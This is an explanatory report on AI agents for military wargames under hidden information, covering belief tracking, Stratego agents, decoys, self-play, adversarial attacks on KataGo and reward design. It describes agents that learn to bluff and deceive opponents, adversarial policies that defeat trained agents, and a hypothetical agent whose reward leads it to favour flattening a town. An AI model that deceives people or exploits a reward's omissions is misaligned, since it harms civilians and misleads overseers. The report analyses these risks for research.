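The staff planning a river crossing may not know whether there is a battalion on the far bank. StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide enemy forces, and researchers have since built agents that beat the best human players at games that hide far more. But unlike war, a game has rules that limit what a player can hide and ensure that what a player does see is true.

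### Keeping track of what might be there

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent receives only observations that depend on the true situation. It keeps a *belief*, a probability for each situation that might be the real one. After each observation, it updates the belief using Bayes' rule: it multiplies each situation's probability by the chance that the situation would have produced the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

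An exact belief soon becomes too large to store. If ten enemy companies can each be in any of 100 hexes, there are 100^10 = 10^20 arrangements. Goodman and colleagues note that exact methods are practical only in toy scenarios.

A *particle filter* approximates the belief with a manageable number of guesses. Suppose a program keeps 1,000 guesses about the enemy's positions, and 300 of them include tanks in a wood. A drone that would spot tanks there 80% of the time flies over and finds none. The program gives those 300 guesses a weight of 0.2 each and leaves the other 700 at 1, so the chance of tanks in the wood falls from 30% to 60/760, or about 8%. It then draws 1,000 new guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights and simulates the units' movement in each one up to the next moment.

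Instead of keeping such a list, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each used a network with a memory component called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which passes a set of numbers from one decision to the next. An enemy unit that disappears into a forest can therefore still affect the agent's choices. Training determines what the network stores, so nobody has to specify it.

Designers can also build the memory by hand. Straka and Schmid gave their 2025 Generals.io agent extra maps showing which cells it had explored, which enemy bases it had found and which cells the enemy must have seen. These maps did not record when it had seen something or how many troops were there, so the agent could not tell fresh information from old.

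### Planning as if the enemy were visible

Once a program has a set of guesses, it can treat each one as a game with nothing hidden, find the best move in each, and choose the move that does best on average. This can work well, but it contains an error called *strategy fusion*.

Suppose that the enemy reserve is equally likely to be at the bridge or the upstream crossing. Blue loses if it crosses where the reserve is and wins if it uses the other crossing. Blue can also commit now to a ferry site downstream, which succeeds 70% of the time wherever the reserve is. The program compares the ferry with waiting until midnight and then choosing a crossing. In the guesses that place the reserve at the bridge, it crosses upstream and wins, and in the others it crosses at the bridge and wins, so waiting appears to succeed every time. But the real commander still will not know where the reserve is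 at midnight, and will win only half the time.

The same error makes reconnaissance look worthless, because every guess already includes the reserve's position. A patrol that finds the reserve actually raises Blue's chance from the ferry's 70% to 100%. One remedy is to combine the guesses in a single search and group the situations that the player cannot tell apart. The program must then choose one crossing for both cases, and the advantage of waiting disappears.

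Another difficulty is that the right belief depends on the opponent's habits. In poker, a large bet from a player who never bluffs means a strong hand, but the same bet from a frequent bluffer is weaker evidence of one. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) handles this by working out both players' strategies together. The program plays against itself repeatedly and records, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done, which is called its *regret*. If calling a bet has built up a regret of 3 and folding a regret of 1, the program next calls 75% of the time and folds 25%.

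In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Bluffing emerges because opponents can easily read a player who never bluffs. According to Goodman and colleagues, a related method produced a strong strategy for six-player Texas hold'em in 8 days on 64 processor cores.

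Poker, however, has little hidden information, since a Texas hold'em player holds one of only 1,326 possible hands. CFR in its basic form keeps a record for every situation a player can distinguish, and compressed versions have handled about 10^14 such situations. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that Stratego would require handling a number more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

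### From poker to Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player tries to capture the enemy's flag. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, which can be done in more than 10^33 ways. Players can see the positions of their opponent's pieces but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board.

DeepNash, the DeepMind Stratego agent that Perolat and colleagues describe, learned entirely by self-play and did not use search. In a game like Stratego, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's training method penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy until learning settles, then uses the settled policy as the next reference and repeats the process. In small games, this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of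 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and reached third place.

DeepNash also learned to bluff and protect information. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak, unidentified scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. The opponent brought up a spy, the only piece that can defeat the highest rank by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout. In another game, DeepNash declined to capture a middle-ranking piece, probably because the capture would have revealed its own second-strongest piece.

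DeepNash was weaker than the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger agent, Ataraxos. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, with about a thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash and about a five-hundredth of the computing cost.

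Ataraxos uses search to choose its moves. A network trained on the program's own practice games generates likely identities for the hidden enemy pieces. The program plays out each candidate move under many of these guesses, averages the results and adjusts its policy before choosing. It avoids the midnight-crossing error because both simulated players choose their moves based on what they could see.

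Agents have also advanced in games other than Stratego. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) introduced Obscuro, the first superhuman agent for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro relies on search and runs on consumer hardware. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their new agent, trained for seven days on four GPUs, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The 2025 Generals.io agent had won about a tenth of its games against the top five players.

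Hidden information within fixed rules is therefore no longer the barrier that Goodman and colleagues described in 2020. They thought agents would struggle to judge the value of gathering information, bluff and second-guess an opponent, but agents now do all three better than champions.

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos learned from 208 billion steps of play, in a simulator designed to update about 10 million boards a second. At 86 steps a second, the speed of Dstl's coastal defence project, 208 billion steps would take about 77 years.

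### A bonus for scouting

Goodman and colleagues suggested adding a reward bonus for visible terrain and scouting when agents could not learn the value of information. The agents would then look around as a sensible player does.

A scouting bonus can reward useless information, because information is valuable only when it can change a decision. The patrol at the river is worth sending because the ferry succeeds only 70% of the time. If the ferry always succeeded, finding the reserve would be worth nothing, but the bonus would be the same. The size of the bonus is also hard to set. If it is too large, the agent may explore instead of trying to win, much as Corbett's squad may have learned to approach the enemy instead of destroying it. The bonus also does not reward concealment, which DeepNash valued above a capture.

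The 2025 Generals.io agent received extra rewards for land, troops and captured castles. Its 2026 successor learned only from wins and losses and became much stronger, so extra rewards are not necessary when games are fast to simulate. They remain a reasonable shortcut in a slow simulator, where an agent may never play enough battles to learn how useful a patrol is, provided that the designers check whether the agent still tries to win.

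### An enemy that is not on the list

Stratego's 10^33 arrangements all contain the same 40 pieces, and each capture shortens the list of pieces that remain. A military staff has no complete list of enemy forces. The enemy may have a brigade intelligence missed or a jammer nobody has encountered before. Goodman and colleagues also point out that a player may not know what an enemy unit can do even when it is in plain view.

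Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an enemy plan that military planners have not considered. Suppose they assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible plans, but the enemy is following a fourth. A report arrives that would have a 2% chance under the first plan and a 1% chance under each of the other two. The planners' probability for the first plan rises from 50% to 67%, even though the enemy is not following it, because the report is twice as likely under that plan as under either of the others they considered.

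Before the report arrived, its overall chance was only 1.5%. A program could treat such a low figure as a sign that something is wrong with the list and alert the staff. It could also include an entry for "something else". If the program gives that entry a 5% chance at first, and assumes that it would produce such a report 20% of the time, the report raises the entry's chance to 41%. But a program cannot simulate "something else", so it can warn the staff without being able to suggest a plan.

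Particle filters and learned beliefs have the same limit. Sokota and colleagues trained the network that guesses hidden pieces to handle unfamiliar positions, since people play differently from Ataraxos, but those positions were still legal and made of the same 40 pieces.

### Reports in place of sight

In a video game with fog of war, the player immediately sees whatever any friendly unit sees, whereas a commander depends on what units report. A company that comes under fire will report that first, perhaps with a rough estimate of the enemy's strength, and will leave out most of what it can see. Goodman and colleagues call this *information flow*. They found no such restriction in any of the games they compared, including the two commercial wargames, but expected future wargames to need one.

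In discussing teams of learning agents, the same survey says that wargaming agents can be assumed to have all information all the time. This fairly described the software it covered, but the assumption removes the problem the survey had just identified. The survey also lists restricted information flow as an area needing research, and gives it as one reason AI could not soon play a large part in exercises with many communicating headquarters.

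Reports lose value quickly as they age. If a tank column moves at 30 km/h, it may be 20 km from the position given in a 40-minute-old report. A patrol that sends no report may have found nothing, lost its radio or been captured.

Repeated reports can mislead as much as missing ones. Suppose a patrol has a 90% chance of reporting tanks in the north if the enemy's main force is there and a 10% chance if it is not. A staff that initially puts the probability that the force is there at 50% should raise it to 90% after one report. If a second, independent patrol reports the same thing, the staff should raise it to nearly 99%. But if the second report is just the first one passed on by another headquarters, the staff should stay at 90%.

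Unreliable reports are easier to build into training than an unknown enemy. Programmers can route the simulated units' messages to the agent through a system that delays, loses or repeats some of them. Goodman and colleagues suggest neural networks shaped like the communication network, with units as points and radio links as connections, which might learn to recognise when two reports describe the same tank. Other methods treat sending a message as a move that carries a penalty, or let each unit act only on what it sees itself. Designers still need to know how often real reports are late or wrong, which military exercises could show if someone recorded both what each unit saw and what it reported.

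### Decoys

So far, the mistakes in the evidence have been accidental. An enemy can also cause them. In the example of the northern sighting, suppose that the enemy's main force is elsewhere and that it has placed decoys in the north, so that the sighting has an 80% chance even under the feint. The belief that the main force is in the north should then be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

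The sighting is now almost worthless as evidence. An agent trained without decoys still becomes 90% confident in it, because nine out of ten such sightings were right in its practice battles. The table shows how the belief depends on the quality of the decoys.

| Chance of the sighting under a feint | Correct belief that the main force is in the north |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (no decoys) | 90% |
| 0.4 | 69% |
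| 0.8 | 53% |
| 0.9 (perfect decoys) | 50% |

A military decoy makes the enemy's observation false, whereas a Stratego board never shows a piece that isn't there. When DeepNash bluffed with a scout, the scout was real, and the opponent drew the wrong conclusion from a true observation.

An agent could learn to allow for decoys if the simulator included them and its opponent could place them. Self-play would then teach one side when to use decoys and the other when to doubt a sighting. But the designers have to supply the figure of 0.8, which depends on the decoy, the sensor, the distance and the weather. An agent that trains with the figure varied evenly between 0.1 and 0.8 learns to act on the average, 0.45, and becomes 67% confident in the sighting, which is better than 90% but still too high. Unlike ordinary errors in a combat model, this is one that an enemy works to keep from being corrected.

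Checking a second source helps if the enemy has not tampered with it. If intercepted radio traffic is seven times as likely when the main force really is in the north, this raises the belief from 53% to 89%. In 1944, the Allies tampered with several sources at once. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) recounts how Operation Fortitude used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that the invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, which kept German troops away from Normandy. Three independent sources that each favour the north by nine to one would raise a 50% belief to 99.9%. If the enemy has faked all three as convincingly as in the example, the belief should reach only 59%.

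The same article describes Russia's use of Chinese-made inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems. Some aircraft replicas cost only a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers say certain models also imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment. Ukraine uses similar decoys, some made of wood. The decoys are meant to make the other side spend time checking each target and fire expensive missiles at some of the fakes. If there is one convincing decoy for every real launcher, an attacker who can't tell them apart needs twice as many missiles for each launcher it destroys.

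Nobody outside the two armies knows how well these decoys work. The claims about heat and radar come from advertising that *The Daily Telegraph* found in an investigation. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports that Russia imported at least $121.8 million of Chinese goods in the customs category that includes such decoys, but the category also covers camping equipment. An agent's designers would have to estimate the chance of a false sighting from evidence like this.

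Deception can also corrupt an agent's training data. If people label an inflatable tank as a real one, a detection system trained on that image learns to make the same mistake. The scouting bonus does not help, since an agent earns it for seeing the terrain whether or not the tanks there are real.

### Agents that deceive

DeepNash learned to bluff without being told to, because bluffing helped it win. Perolat and colleagues call these moves bluffs only because a human observer would naturally describe them that way. The 2025 Generals.io agent similarly learned feints and sidesteps that, according to Straka and Schmid, even the top human players do not use.

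Military work on the subject is at an earlier stage. *Military Deception* (2019), a RAND commentary, raised the possibility that deception might be the most important military use of AI. In 2021, the US Army Research Laboratory built ARL Battlespace, a networked wargame in which people and AI agents play on both sides, for a project on deception and decision aids. The lab reported only initial results. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws on the war in Ukraine, discusses how drones, AI and commercial sensors are changing deception.

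Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs an explicit model of what its opponent believes. Goodman and colleagues considered this unnecessary in a wargame with two opposed sides, where an agent can learn both sides' strategies together. The Stratego results support this view, because an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the opponent believes. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want AI that helps players understand adversaries who act on uncertainties and false impressions. They write about conflict between states with nuclear and other advanced weapons, which can end in catastrophe for every side. In a nuclear crisis, a convincing feint that would make a game opponent defend the wrong place might instead persuade the enemy that an attack is about to begin, and the enemy might strike first.

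## What happens when the opponent or the situation changes?

An enemy that falls for a feint will watch for one next time, and by then it may have new weapons or be fighting on different terrain. Most agents stop learning when their training ends, so the training has to prepare them for opponents and situations they have not met.

### When both sides learn

Self-play can cycle at rock-paper-scissors because the best move changes as the opponent learns. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game against an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is then the agent's best move. Once the opponent shifts to playing scissors half the time and the others a quarter each, paper earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and becomes the worst move, even though the rules are the same. Researchers call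 such a problem *non-stationary*.

Non-stationarity also makes progress hard to measure. An agent that trains against a copy of itself wins about half its games however good it becomes, so its win rate doesn't show whether it is steadily improving or cycling through the same strategies. Goodman and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" effect. Berner and colleagues avoided it by regularly testing OpenAI Five against a fixed set of agents of known skill.

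### Pools and leagues

When training includes games against past opponents, an agent that forgets how to beat them loses those games. If a pool holds equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors specialists, an agent that switches entirely to paper beats the rock specialists but loses as often to the scissors specialists.

Training against a small pool of earlier agents can help against some opponents and not others. In Generals.io, self-play alone produced an agent that attacked too readily, which experienced players could exploit. Straka and Schmid corrected this partly with extra rewards and partly by training each new agent against its three most recent predecessors. The agent trained against the pool won 70.2% of 2,000 games against one that had only the extra rewards. Against an agent trained to imitate people, however, each won 73.6% of its games.

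Even with a pool, the newest agent may be a specialist. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new agent learns the best reply to the pool's average play and then joins the pool, the pool approaches equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors, but each member plays only one move. Any single member is therefore easy to beat, even though the pool as a whole is hard to beat. One solution is to pick a member at random before each game. DeepMind (2019) did something similar with an early AlphaStar, using what it called a "Nash distribution" of agents against professional players.

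That early version won its first ten games against professionals and then lost a live game to Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. He repeatedly flew a few units into its base and withdrew them, and AlphaStar's army kept turning back to deal with them. For the later version that reached Grandmaster level, DeepMind trained three groups of agents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains who played whom:

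| Group | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all past players | Become strong against everyone |
| Main exploiters | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the current main agents |
| League exploiters | All past players | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. If an exploiter found an early rush that beat the main agents, its frozen copy stayed in the league, so the main agents had to learn a defence and keep it. The training program could then reset the exploiter to the original agent that imitated people, and the exploiter would start looking for another weakness.

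### Blue is not a copy of Red

Self-play is simplest when the sides are alike. A Go program can play both colours with one network and learn about both from every game. At the river, Blue has bridging engineers and wants to cross, while Red has a dug-in battalion and wants to delay the crossing. A policy that has only learned to cross defends poorly. Goodman and colleagues conclude that self-play can't easily be used when the sides differ in this way.

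The alternative is to train separate Blue and Red policies against each other, but they are harder to keep in balance. If Blue is strong enough to win every practice battle, every plan has the same result and neither side learns much. Designers can handicap Blue at first, or use the "win or learn fast" principle, which makes larger changes to a policy while it is losing.

Designers must also decide how closely Red should follow enemy doctrine, which balancing the two sides does not settle. A Red policy trained only to win may adopt tactics the real enemy would never use, and Blue then learns to counter those tactics instead of the enemy's. If designers confine Red to the enemy's known doctrine, Blue may come to depend on habits the enemy can drop. Dstl's coastal agent is an extreme case of the second problem because it only ever faced one fixed plan.

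### What an equilibrium guarantees

Unequal sides make training harder, but they do not prevent a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that Blue can attack the bridge or cross upstream, and that Red can defend only one of them. Blue's chances of success, invented for this example, are:

| | Red defends the bridge | Red defends upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks the bridge | 30% | 90% |
| Blue crosses upstream | 70% | 10% |

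If Blue tosses a coin, it succeeds half the time whichever site Red defends. Red can hold Blue to the same 50% by defending the bridge two times in three. Red may even know that Blue is tossing a coin, as long as it does not see the result. In symbols, with *V* as Blue's chance of success,

max over Blue's policies of (min over Red's policies of *V*) = min over Red's policies of (max over Blue's policies of *V*)

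This equality holds whenever one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains simulated humanoid robots against an attacker, starts from the same result but warns that an attacker trained this way may stop improving, in which case the defender overfits to a weak opponent. The guarantee applies only at the exact equilibrium, which training may not reach.

*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium by how much a perfect opponent gains over the equilibrium result. If Blue attacks the bridge 60% of the time, Red can always defend the bridge and cut Blue's chance of success to 46%, compared with 50% at equilibrium, so Blue's exploitability is 4 percentage points.

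Equilibrium play also fails to exploit a predictable opponent. If Red always defends the bridge out of habit, choosing a crossing by coin toss still gives Blue a 50% chance of success, while crossing upstream gives 70%. But if Red expects Blue to cross upstream and defends there, Blue's chance falls to 10%. Modelling the opponent can therefore help even in a two-sided fight, provided the model is accurate.

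### When both sides can lose

In a crisis, both governments may want to avoid escalation, and then one side's gain is no longer always the other's loss. Suppose each can advance into a disputed town or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one advances, it scores 2 and the other scores −1. If both advance, they start a war and score −10 each.

Suppose there are two equilibria, one in which Blue advances and Red holds back, and one in which the roles are reversed. In each, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Blue's developers might train an agent in a run that settles on the first equilibrium, while Red's train theirs in a run that settles on the second. Both agents have learned equilibrium strategies, but when they meet, both advance. This kind of mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a side at least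 its equilibrium payoff whatever the other side does.

With three parties, a strategy may not guarantee a party its expected share, even when their interests are wholly opposed. Suppose three militias want a town and any two together can take it. Each might expect to get it a third of the time, but if two cooperate, the third gets nothing, whatever it does. Six-player poker programs do well without such a guarantee, but the rules of poker forbid collusion.

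Goodman and colleagues' view that an agent needs no elaborate model of its opponent has held up fairly well for a battle over a bridge. But they made an exception for games in which players have some reason to cooperate. That exception covers alliances, neutral states and nuclear crises, where an agent needs some idea of what the other side wants and expects. The agent's designers must also decide how much avoiding a war is worth, which is part of the problem of writing the aim of an operation as a reward.

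### Opponents that win by playing badly

Even in two-sided games, trained agents can be much further from equilibrium than their results suggest. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze each robot's policy and trained an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, to beat it, using less than 3% as many steps.

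In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker fell into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Limp or randomly moving blockers won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

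Goodman and colleagues cite another game from the same work, a penalty shoot-out in which the goalkeeper wins by collapsing. This game is weaker evidence, because goalkeepers that did nothing or moved at random also won 30% to 50% of games against some kickers.

Go programs are more skilled than these robots, but they can also be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network while planning its moves. Trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It won by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture.

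The adversary was otherwise a bad player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the ranking is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play had not removed this circularity even after KataGo reached superhuman strength.

Search did not remove this weakness either. Goodman and colleagues had suggested that AlphaZero managed without a variety of opponents because its search could detect problems that a learned policy missed. KataGo uses the same kind of search, yet the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

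### Trying to close the gap

Gleave and colleagues found that retraining a robot against one adversary protected the robot from that adversary, but a new one could still beat it. They hoped that several rounds of retraining might protect it more widely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea and two others on KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92% of games, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning. The defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker beat it in 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computing. More search made the defender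 harder to beat, so the training gave partial protection. Using a different type of neural network did not help, so the researchers suspected that self-play itself caused the weakness.

A person can easily learn to spot the ring attack, but the defended programs seemed to learn only particular versions of it, and small changes to the surrounding stones were enough to defeat them again. Go should also be an easy game to defend because it has few legal moves and no hidden information.

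This kind of attack would be harder in war, because it needs many practice games against the agent or a good copy. An enemy could capture software used in thousands of drones and test it repeatedly, but would learn much less about a planning agent that a headquarters consults a few times a month. Secrecy does not fully protect an agent, though. The attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Freezing a policy once it has passed its tests, as is normal for safety-critical software, also gives an attacker a fixed target.

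People have also found weaknesses without training a program to look for them. In 2017, players beat OpenAI's early one-against-one Dota 2 agent by luring its computer-controlled troops into chasing them around the map until its towers fell. OpenAI later opened OpenAI Five to the public, partly to find out whether anyone could exploit it consistently. Teams won only 42 games against it in total, which does not suggest that a winning trick spread among players. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, also held up against a champion who had looked for its weaknesses beforehand. Both programs did well against people, but a program trained to beat them might still find weaknesses, as one did with KataGo, which had also looked unbeatable.

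### A different map

An agent can fail when the map or scenario changes, even if the opponent stays the same. For example, an agent that always plays the same Pac-Man level can memorise a route through it and learn nothing useful about the next. Such changes hardly matter in chess, where a program gains nothing from being able to play on a smaller board. Goodman and colleagues warn that some researchers train and test on only one scenario even when the game has many.

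Varying the training games helps, within limits. Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes and equipment in OpenAI Five's games. Although the heroes all came from the same pool of seventeen, they could form about 4.9 million pairs of opposing teams, so the agent had to learn skills that generalised beyond one line-up.

Another method generates new levels automatically and makes them harder as the agent improves. For the river crossing, a program could vary the river's width, the roads and the position of the woods. Agents that train on generated levels overfit less, though they still depend on what the generator can produce.

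Search handles unseen maps better than a learned policy does because it works out the consequences of a plan on the current map. If the bridge is missing, the simulated company cannot cross there, and the program drops the plan. A policy that learned to head for the bridge has to detect that its usual response no longer applies. Goodman and colleagues found support for this in the MicroRTS and General Video Game AI competitions. Both tested programs on some maps or levels that entrants had not seen, and the winners of both relied on planning and search.

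The evidence comes from small games that have the fast simulators search requires. One compromise is to train a network on many maps to estimate who is winning, then use its estimates in a short search that chooses among scripts.

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers have tuned their methods to standard benchmarks, which makes the methods harder to use elsewhere. Even among Atari games, the choice of games can change which of two well-known algorithms ranks higher. Castro notes that reinforcement learning has a growing number of real-world successes, but that most, if not all, needed a team of experts in the field. A brigade staff will not have such a team to adapt an agent to an unfamiliar river.

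### New weapons and new rules

When a new weapon appears, the developers can retrain the agent from scratch or adapt the old one. OpenAI's "surgery" is a method for adapting it. If the agent needs a new input, such as whether a drone is jammed, the engineers add the input but set its connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first makes exactly the same choices as before. Training then gradually teaches it to use the new information.

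After the match against the world champions, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five had used, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery had therefore left the old agent well short of what the method could achieve. But the researchers roughly estimated that restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months instead of ten. Surgery therefore suits a system that must stay usable while the rules keep changing, though a fresh start makes more sense once they have settled.

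Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to avoid some retraining. Designers would describe each type of unit to the network with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what the unit can do, rather than with a separate label. Units with similar abilities would get similar lists, so if a new tank's list fell between those of two tanks the agent had trained on, the agent could treat it as something in between. The idea was untested, and it would work best for new versions of familiar equipment.

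An agent that describes each weapon with an embedding, a list of numbers for properties such as speed and warhead, might fail when a new weapon differs in a property the list leaves out. In 2024, Russia began using drones in Ukraine that the pilot steers through a thin fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine followed. Radio jamming cannot stop these drones, but their speed and warhead are much the same as those of radio-controlled ones. If the embedding has no number for resistance to jamming, the two types look almost identical to the agent, and it will go on sending jammers to protect its tanks. Someone has to notice that resistance to jamming matters before they can add it to the embedding.

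Keeping up with a changing enemy is limited more by data than by computing time. Dstl's small agents each took less than two days to train and test, and a team could repeat that every week. But the simulator must first represent the new drone, which means estimating how often it hits. If the true rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 recorded attacks. An army at war that records tens of thousands of drone flights may collect that many quickly, but an army at peace has to wait for an ally's data, and the enemy may have changed the drone again by the time the data arrive.

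## How can the aim of an operation be written as a reward?

An army can retrain an agent when the enemy changes its drones, but someone still has to tell the agent what to aim for. In Go, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the rules determine which has happened. At the river, the brigade's orders might be to take the crossing this week with acceptable casualties, keep the bridge fit for heavy lorries, spare the town, and avoid drawing a neutral neighbour into the war. These aims conflict, and the orders give no number for acceptable casualties.

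Aims also change during a war. In June 1950, the United Nations asked its members to help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. By October, UN forces were crossing into the North to unify the country. After China intervened, Washington settled for a ceasefire near the old border. An agent trained in June to maximise a fixed reward would have been pursuing the wrong aim by October, and again a year later.

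Many wargames, such as *Flashpoint Campaigns*, combine multiple aims into *victory points* by scoring each feature of the outcome and adding up the scores. Goodman and colleagues warn that this conversion may be unsatisfactory and that a badly balanced scale can make an agent behave implausibly.

### A price for casualties

Suppose that the staff has two plans for the bridge. Plan A takes it in 2 days with 400 casualties, and plan B takes it in 4 days with 100. The designers award 1,000 points for the bridge and deduct 50 points a day and *w* points per casualty:

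score of A = 1,000 − 2 × 50 − 400*w* = 900 − 400*w*

score of B = 1,000 − 4 × 50 − 100*w* = 800 − 100*w*

Doing nothing scores 0.

| *w* | Plan A | Plan B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 860 | 790 | A |
| 0.5 | 700 | 750 | B |
| 5 | −1,100 | 300 | B |
| 10 | −3,100 | −200 | Do nothing |

Plan A scores best when *w* is below 1/3, plan B when *w* is between 1/3 and 8, and never attacking when *w* is above 8. A designer who raises *w* from 5 to 10 to make the agent more careful will therefore get an agent that stays on its own bank.

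Nobody in the chain of command has stated *w*. Plan A saves two days but causes 300 more casualties than Plan B, so choosing between them means deciding whether getting the bridge a day earlier is worth 150 casualties. Few commanders would put an answer in writing. Making the bridge worth more does not change the choice, because both plans take it and gain the same extra points. If the bridge were worth 10,000 points, the agent would attack at any *w* below 98, but it would still switch from Plan A to Plan B at 1/3.

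Anything the designers leave out of the score has a weight of zero. Suppose the agent finds plan C, which flattens the town with artillery and takes the bridge in one day with 50 casualties. Plan C scores 950 − 50*w* and beats plans A and B at every *w*, because the score has no term for civilian deaths. A staff officer would reject plan C immediately, but training would reinforce it. This would happen even with a perfectly accurate simulator, so better validation would not fix it.

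### Points along the way

A reward is *sparse* if the agent seldom receives it. If the only reward is for taking the bridge, an untrained agent moving its units at random will almost never earn it, so it has almost nothing to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way, such as points for getting closer to the bridge.

OpenAI Five's hand-made reward gave the agent 5 points for a win, subtracted 1 when one of its heroes died, and added small amounts for gold and experience throughout the match. It also subtracted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill might otherwise have led the agent to overvalue it. Setting these values well takes an expert's knowledge of how the rewards overlap.

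Goodman and colleagues report that the designers hardly changed this reward during the project. OpenAI could check it by counting wins. If an agent had collected gold but lost, the engineers would have known that the points were wrong. An operation has no agreed final result to check the points against.

Some shaping is provably harmless. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can give each situation a value Φ and pay the agent for increases in that value without changing which policy is best. With γ as the discount factor, the extra reward for moving from situation *s* to *s′* is

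F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, a company might earn 10 points for each kilometre it advances, lose 10 for each kilometre it withdraws, and have the net total cancelled when the battle ends. The agent then gets feedback at each step, but every plan receives zero extra points overall, so a company gains nothing by moving back and forth. Corbett's squad, which earned points for approaching the enemy, had no such safeguard. This kind of shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of plans, so it does not correct a wrong penalty for casualties.

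Natural scores such as losses and ground gained can also mislead an agent in the short term. Goodman and colleagues point out that a force may have to take casualties now to gain a position that helps it later. Suppose a force takes 30 casualties in a feint, at *w* = 1, and the main crossing is worth 1,000 points. Early in training, the agent's crossings succeed only 1% of the time. The feint and crossing together then average 10 − 30 = −20 points, so the agent learns to stay put. If it had practised until the crossing worked half the time, the same plan would have averaged 470 points.

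One remedy is a *curriculum*, in which the agent starts with easy cases. It could first practise battles in which a company is already across, then progressively earlier stages of the operation. Another is *intrinsic motivation*, an extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. Both help the agent find good plans under a given score. Goodman and colleagues also note that the victory points themselves can discourage exploration, because they reflect their designers' ideas about how to win. If each village on the road to the bridge earns 50 points, the agent has a reason not to bypass the villages, even if that is the better manoeuvre.

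### When the game stops before the war does

Players who gamble everything on the last turn are responding sensibly to a score that leaves out the next day. Suppose the game ends at midnight on day 4 and whoever holds the bridge then gets 1,000 points. Committing the reserve in the final hour raises Blue's chance of holding it from 60% to 75%, which adds 150 points to the expected score. If this causes 100 casualties at *w* = 1, the agent still gains 50 points on average. An enemy armoured division arrives on day 5 on the flank that the reserve was guarding, but this doesn't affect the score because the game has ended.

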